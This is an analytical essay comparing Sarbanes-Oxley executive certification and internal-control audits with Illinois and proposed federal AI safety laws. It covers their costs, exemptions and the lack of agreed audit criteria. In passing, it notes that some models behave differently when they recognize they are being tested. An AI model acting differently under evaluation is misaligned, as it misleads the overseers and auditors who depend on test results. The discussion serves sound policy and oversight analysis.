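| What is forbidden | Knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression | Making a materially false or misleading statement |
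| Exception | Good faith, if reasonable in the circumstances | Good faith, if reasonable in the circumstances |

The exception makes sense in Illinois, where the ban does not mention whether the developer knew the statement was false. A developer that carelessly publishes a wrong test result breaks the Illinois law, because carelessness is not reasonable, but an honest and careful mistake is excused. Defense lawyers would still invoke the same exception under the federal bill, but it matters less there, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate will rarely be making it in good faith.

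The federal ban is also much narrower. It would not cover a misleading blog post or, apparently, a lie to the yearly auditor. The Illinois ban would cover a large developer's lie to its auditor about following the framework. Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids officers and directors to mislead or coerce an auditor in order to falsify the accounts. The federal bill has no such clause, although it separately penalizes the largest developers for material misrepresentations in their replies to an IVO's assessment.

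All these penalties are civil and fall on the company. The bill provides for prison only when someone willfully violates an emergency order restricting a dangerous model, or directs someone else to. That person could face up to ten years and a $1 million fine, the same maximum penalties that Section 906 sets for a knowing falsehood. An executive who approved a false report about the model would not risk prison under this bill. General federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency, and that could cover reports sent to the Department of Commerce. But prosecutors would have to work out who was responsible for the lie, and a signature would make that much easier.

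Illinois does make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a danger. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. These requirements partly serve the same purpose as the fourth statement in Section 302.

### Rules that do bind leaders

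California came close to requiring an executive's signature in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models send the state's attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the harm the model could cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent it, and to describe how the officer had verified compliance. An early draft would have let a developer escape most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had hazardous capabilities. Legislators removed the perjury clause, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill's audit clause would also have required the lead auditor's signature. Illinois has now enacted a very similar audit clause, but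 without the executive's statement.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook, part of a $5 billion privacy settlement, requires its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company's privacy program complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. Designated compliance officers must certify separately, and a false certificate exposes the signer to civil and criminal penalties. In 2023 the commission accused the company of violating the order, citing gaps that an independent assessor had found in the program, but it did not charge Zuckerberg with false certification.

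California's privacy agency requires a narrower certification. Under rules in force since January 2026, businesses that handle personal data in risky ways, such as using it to train some automated decision systems, must assess the risks. A member of the executive team who is directly responsible for those assessments must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out and that the information it submits about them is true, but does not have to attest that the data processing is safe.

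*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI (2026)*, a preprint, proposes personal certification for AI companies, along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It objects that developers face no personal liability if they misrepresent their models' capabilities, safety tests or readiness for release. Of these, readiness is the difficult one to certify. An executive can certify that a model passed the tests set for it, but "ready" could also mean "safe enough".

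### What an AI executive could truthfully sign

The six statements in Section 302 could be rewritten to accompany a developer's report on a new model:

| Section 302 | Version for an AI developer | Could an executive sign it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the report | I have read this report. | Yes |
| Nothing untrue or misleading | As far as I know, it contains no false statement and leaves out no result that would change a reader's view of the risk. | Yes |
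| Fair presentation | It fairly presents the results of the tests we ran. | Yes |
| Fair presentation, taken further | The model is safe. | No |
| Responsible for controls | I am responsible for our framework. Failed tests and incidents reach me, and within the last 90 days I checked that staff followed it. | Yes, if the company has built the reporting lines |
| Disclosure to the auditor | I have told the auditor and the board of every known breach of the framework, and of any attempt to hide or alter test results. | Yes |
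| Later changes | The report lists every significant change to the model or its safeguards since the tests. | Yes, if someone keeps track |

Suppose a laboratory's framework requires 40 tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff ran only 37 before the launch. The chief executive could not truthfully certify without qualification that the company had followed its framework, but could certify that it had done so except for three named tests, and that the auditor knew about them. This written record would be useful, and producing it would require no scientific breakthrough.

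Certifying that "the model is safe" is different because no agreed method can establish it. When a finance chief certifies that accounts are presented fairly, accounting rules determine most of what that means. AI has no comparable rules for adding up risk. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Adding "as far as I know" would make the statement easy to sign but nearly worthless.

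When executives decide to release a model, somebody must have judged the remaining risk acceptable. A law could require that person to sign a statement such as "I approved this release after reading these results, and I judged the remaining risk acceptable for the following reasons." Prosecuting someone for bad judgment on that basis would be hard, but the signature would identify who made the decision and what they had read. A chief executive who had not read the results would have to read them before signing or lie.

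## Auditing internal controls: procedure, cost and effect

An executive who certifies a company's accounts relies on its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its financial reports. Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess these controls every year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on them, called an attestation. Many companies now need only management's assessment. In 2020, according to Cunningham, companies filed 6,205 reports under Section 404(a) and 3,142 under Section 404(b).

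Section 404(b) is the most expensive part of the Act and probably the most disputed. It also most closely resembles what AI audit laws require, because the auditor examines how a company manages a risk as well as what it reports.

### How an auditor tests controls

Auditors follow a PCAOB standard, AS 2201, which the board adopted in 2007 to replace a more prescriptive version that companies had found too costly. The work goes roughly as follows:

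1. The auditor picks the accounts where a material error, one big enough to matter to investors, is most likely. At a software company that means revenue long before office furniture.
2. The auditor traces transactions from the contract to the ledger, asks what could go wrong at each point, and identifies the controls that should stop it.
3. The auditor judges whether each control would work if staff carried it out properly.
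4. The auditor finds out whether they did, by questioning and watching staff, inspecting records and repeating some of the checks.
5. The auditor grades each flaw as a deficiency, a significant deficiency (serious enough for the audit committee to hear about) or a material weakness.
6. The auditor gives an opinion on the controls as they stood on the last day of the financial year. One material weakness is enough to make it adverse.

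The grade depends on how large an error could have got through and how likely that was. No error need actually have occurred.

Suppose a machinery maker requires a sales manager to read every contract above $1 million before the finance department records the revenue. One year the manager skips half of them. The auditor reads all the contracts and finds the recorded revenue is correct, so the accounts get a clean opinion while the controls probably get an adverse one. The next year the manager reads every contract, but a salesperson has secretly promised a large customer that it can return its machines. The control operated as designed, but the recorded revenue is wrong, and both opinions will be clean unless the auditor discovers the promise.

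### What the audits cost

In the early years, Section 404 cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million, according to surveys that Cunningham cites. Costs then fell by between 16% and 31%, partly because companies had finished documenting their controls for the first time, but later rose again. Recent budgets average $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) above $10 billion spend about $2 million, and those with less than $1 billion spend about $1 million, which is a much heavier burden relative to their size.

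These totals include management's own work, which a company must do even if it is exempt from attestation. The attestation itself seems to cost much less. When the SEC exempted a group of low-revenue companies in 2020, it expected each to save $210,000 a year, about half of it in audit fees. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that audit firms would lose $400 million if the SEC widened the exemption again. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, expects roughly 1,600 companies to drop attestation, which works out to $250,000 per company.

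Cunningham warns that attestation can cost a young biotechnology company $1 million or more a year. It may sometimes cost that much, but the other estimates suggest that about $250,000 is more typical.

Attestation also has indirect costs. To stay below the size at which it becomes mandatory, some companies have bought back shares, raised dividends or borrowed instead of issuing stock. Cunningham also cites studies that link Section 404(b) to lower research spending and fewer patents.

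### Whether they improve the accounts

Restatements are the crudest measure of the Act's effect. They peaked at 1,788 in 2006. Companies disclosed 479 in 2024, which was 73% below the peak but over 25% more than in 2020. Cunningham takes this pattern to suggest that the Act has not materially reduced errors, but it is about as consistent with the Act having reduced them. Auditors would have found old mistakes when they first tested controls, which would explain the early surge. Restatements have also fallen from their peak by a larger percentage than the number of public companies, which is down less than 40% since the Act. Neither interpretation isolates the effect of Section 404 from other changes after 2002.

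Defenders have a harder time explaining a finding from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The center studied serious restatements, in which a company tells investors to stop relying on its old accounts. In each year from 2013 to 2022, only 8% to 26% of the control reports issued before these restatements named even one of the accounting problems behind them. In most of those years, 50% to 60% of the reports issued afterwards disclosed a material weakness. Cunningham says the reports do more to explain failures afterwards than to warn of them in advance.

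The sample does leave out companies that found a weakness and fixed it before an error reached the accounts, because they had nothing to restate. But some companies are slow to fix the weaknesses they disclose. Of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006, 59% corrected them within a year, and 30% were still reporting the same ones three years later.

Comparisons around a size threshold are better evidence. When Section 404 took effect in 2004, companies with a public float under $75 million could delay compliance. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of this threshold and found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also led managers to report profits more cautiously, with smaller discretionary adjustments. On balance, it reduced the market value of small companies. However, American companies just above the threshold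 had to start both halves of Section 404 at once, under the expensive first standard, so the study does not measure the effect that attestation alone has today.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied small companies whose managers assess internal controls without an auditor's opinion, and estimated how many had undisclosed weaknesses. The exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. The study estimated the costs at $719 million in lower future earnings at companies that left undisclosed weaknesses unrepaired, and a delayed $935 million fall in share values. The savings figure is more reliable than the cost figures because nobody can observe an undisclosed weakness directly. The $935 million is also partly a transfer from investors who overpaid before the fall to those who sold to them.

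*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), the best-known defense of the Act, reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that compliance costs had fallen and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the research could not establish how much of the improvement was due to the Act. The evidence as a whole suggests that attestation makes accounts somewhat more reliable, at a cost that is noticeable for small companies but barely so for large ones. This supports exempting companies below a certain size, and most of the political fight has been over where to set that threshold.

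### Exemptions since 2007

Every major change to Section 404(b) has loosened it:

- In 2007 the PCAOB simplified the audit standard, and the SEC gave management more freedom in how it assesses controls.
- In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million.
- In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion, for up to five years.
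- In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million, provided their public float was below $700 million.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much bigger change. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running would need an attestation, and none would need one in its first five years as a public company, compared with about one year for a large company today. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 19% of public companies, with 93.5% of the market's total public float, would remain covered. Around 60% of the companies that now need an attestation would become exempt. The SEC concedes that attestations improve both the accounts and management's assessments, but it expects lower costs to persuade more companies to go public and stay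 public.

Georgiev thinks the evidence for that is mixed at best, citing studies that attribute the decline in small listings mainly to other causes, such as the preferences of institutional investors. The number of listed companies peaked in 1996, six years before the Act, which supports this view. Georgiev also questions whether Congress gave the SEC the authority to make an exemption designed for small and new companies the norm for public companies. Georgiev considers 93.5% of public float the wrong measure because securities law protects investors company by company. An attestation at a larger company does little to help someone who loses money on a $1.5 billion one.

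The $2 billion threshold is easier to defend than the five-year wait. Enron and WorldCom were both far above $2 billion and had been public for well over five years, so the proposed rule would have covered them. But the wait would exempt some of the largest companies in the country. Georgiev's examples include GE Vernova, the energy-equipment maker that General Electric spun off in 2024, which has a public float of $144 billion and already gets an attestation. It would be exempt until it had reported for five years in its own name. The SEC replies that the wait affects few companies, since 20.7% would be covered without it and 19.2% with it. The difference is around 90 companies, which would include Anthropic.

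Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), far above the proposed $2 billion line. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a non-accelerated filer, a category that needs no attestation and in which any newly listed company starts. Anthropic did not claim the separate status that Congress created in 2012 for new companies with modest revenue.

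If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, the current rules would require its first attestation in the annual report for 2027, due in early 2028. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, the first attestation would come in the report for 2031, though management would still have to assess the controls itself from 2027. At the end of October 2026 the proposal was still pending, and opponents were urging the SEC to withdraw it.

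From January 2028, Illinois will require Anthropic to hire an outside auditor for its safety framework, which covers how the company handles catastrophic risk. If this rule and the one on internal-control audits take effect as written, the safety audits will start about four years before the company needs an audit of its controls over financial reporting.

The history of Section 404(b) suggests that exemptions tend to grow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would build in this tendency by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must take account of gains in efficiency, but these could easily be a reason to lower the thresholds. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law covers, and only Congress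 could then extend the law to that developer.

### What an AI auditor would examine

The yearly audits in both AI texts mostly check whether the developer kept its promises. In the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, they also cover the ban on misleading statements and the developer's quarterly summaries of risks from models it uses internally.

Compliance is easier to audit, but the value of auditing it depends on what the developer promised. If a framework commits a laboratory to 40 named tests before every launch, an auditor can check whether each one was run. Almost any conduct complies with a framework that only requires staff to test "as appropriate", so a developer worried about a bad audit has a reason to keep its framework vague. Illinois lists ten subjects that a framework must address but doesn't specify how demanding the answers must be. The FRONTIER Act would do better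 because it would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Financial auditors seldom face this problem because companies cannot write their own accounting rules.

Both texts also require a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, which resembles Section 404(b). But neither includes an equivalent of Section 404(a). The developer does not have to list its controls, test them or publish a conclusion about them, so the auditor has no claim by management to check and may have to work out what the controls are. Neither text requires an overall opinion on the controls either, so an auditor could write a long report of observations without saying whether the controls work.

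An IVO must judge whether a framework is good enough, which is harder than checking compliance. In financial auditing, a company can repair a bad control in the autumn and still get a clean opinion at the end of December, if the repair has run long enough to test. That would be a poor way to supervise models that developers release and modify throughout the year. The bill instead requires an IVO to report within seven days of learning that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, and to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding it.

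| | Attestation under Section 404(b) | Yearly AI audits | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against | A recognized framework for financial controls | The developer's own framework; in Illinois, also other duties in the law | Whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Serious flaw | Material weakness, defined in the standard | "Material deviations", undefined | "Material weakness", undefined |
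| Time covered | Last day of the financial year | Not specified | Period stated in each report, with updates when findings change |
| If the client withholds evidence | Auditor withdraws or declines to give an opinion | No specific rule | IVO describes the limits in its report |

The last row is important because a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence must refuse to give an opinion, which investors take as a very bad sign. An IVO could record that the developer had denied it access to a model and still call the safeguards adequate. The bill fines developers who refuse reasonable access, but a rule barring IVOs from giving an opinion when they have too little access would be simpler and easy to add.

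### The missing criteria

Financial auditors work with three sets of rules. Accounting standards determine what the accounts should show. A control framework, usually one published by COSO, a group of accounting bodies, describes what good controls look like. The PCAOB's standards govern how the auditor gathers evidence. AI safety has partial substitutes for the control framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but these describe how to organize risk management without specifying how much risk is too much.

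The FRONTIER Act uses the term "material weakness", which in accounting means a flaw that leaves a "reasonable possibility" of a material error. Accountants often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit when deciding what is material, and they read "reasonable possibility" as any chance that is more than remote. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk sets how large a harm must be but not how likely it must be. Using the accountants' probability threshold would be a mistake, because it disregards remote chances, which is tolerable for a misstated profit but may not be for a pandemic.

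Weighing benefits against risks does not solve this. Two IVOs could agree that a model's worst plausible accident would kill 10,000 people, but one might put the chance at one in 10,000 a year and the other at one in 100. The expected toll would be one death a year on the first estimate and 100 on the second, a difference that could easily decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Both IVOs might be competent and honest, and no agreed test would show whose estimate was closer to the truth.

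*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for auditing the largest developers, defines four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit with restricted access, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2, which requires deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A law could use these levels to specify how thorough an audit must be, which would let readers tell a quick review from an exhaustive one.

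The assurance levels grade the strength of an audit's evidence rather than the safety of the model, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous. The levels are a first attempt at an AI equivalent of the PCAOB's auditing standards, but there is still no equivalent of accounting standards. Until someone writes one, different auditors could be expected to reach similar results in only one of the two federal reviews, the yearly compliance audit.

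### What it might cost a developer

The average control budget under Section 404, $1.6 million, gives a rough sense of the cost for AI developers. It is 0.32% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, and $1.6 million is 0.48% of that annual spending. At the bill's upper threshold of $10 billion over three years, the share would be about 0.05%, though a company that size would also have to pay an IVO to report at least twice a year.

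AI audits could cost far less or far more than this. A small team might check a 30-page framework against a laboratory's records in a few weeks, whereas a finance department has thousands of routine transactions to control. But an IVO that repeats dangerous-capability tests will need computing power and very scarce specialists, and the first audits will include start-up costs, as the first Section 404 audits did. A $16 million audit would cost 3.2% of revenue at the Illinois threshold and 4.8% of yearly AI spending at the lower federal threshold. A laboratory that only just met the federal revenue test of $50 million over three years would spend almost all its yearly revenue on the audit, although it would also be spending 20 times that revenue on AI.
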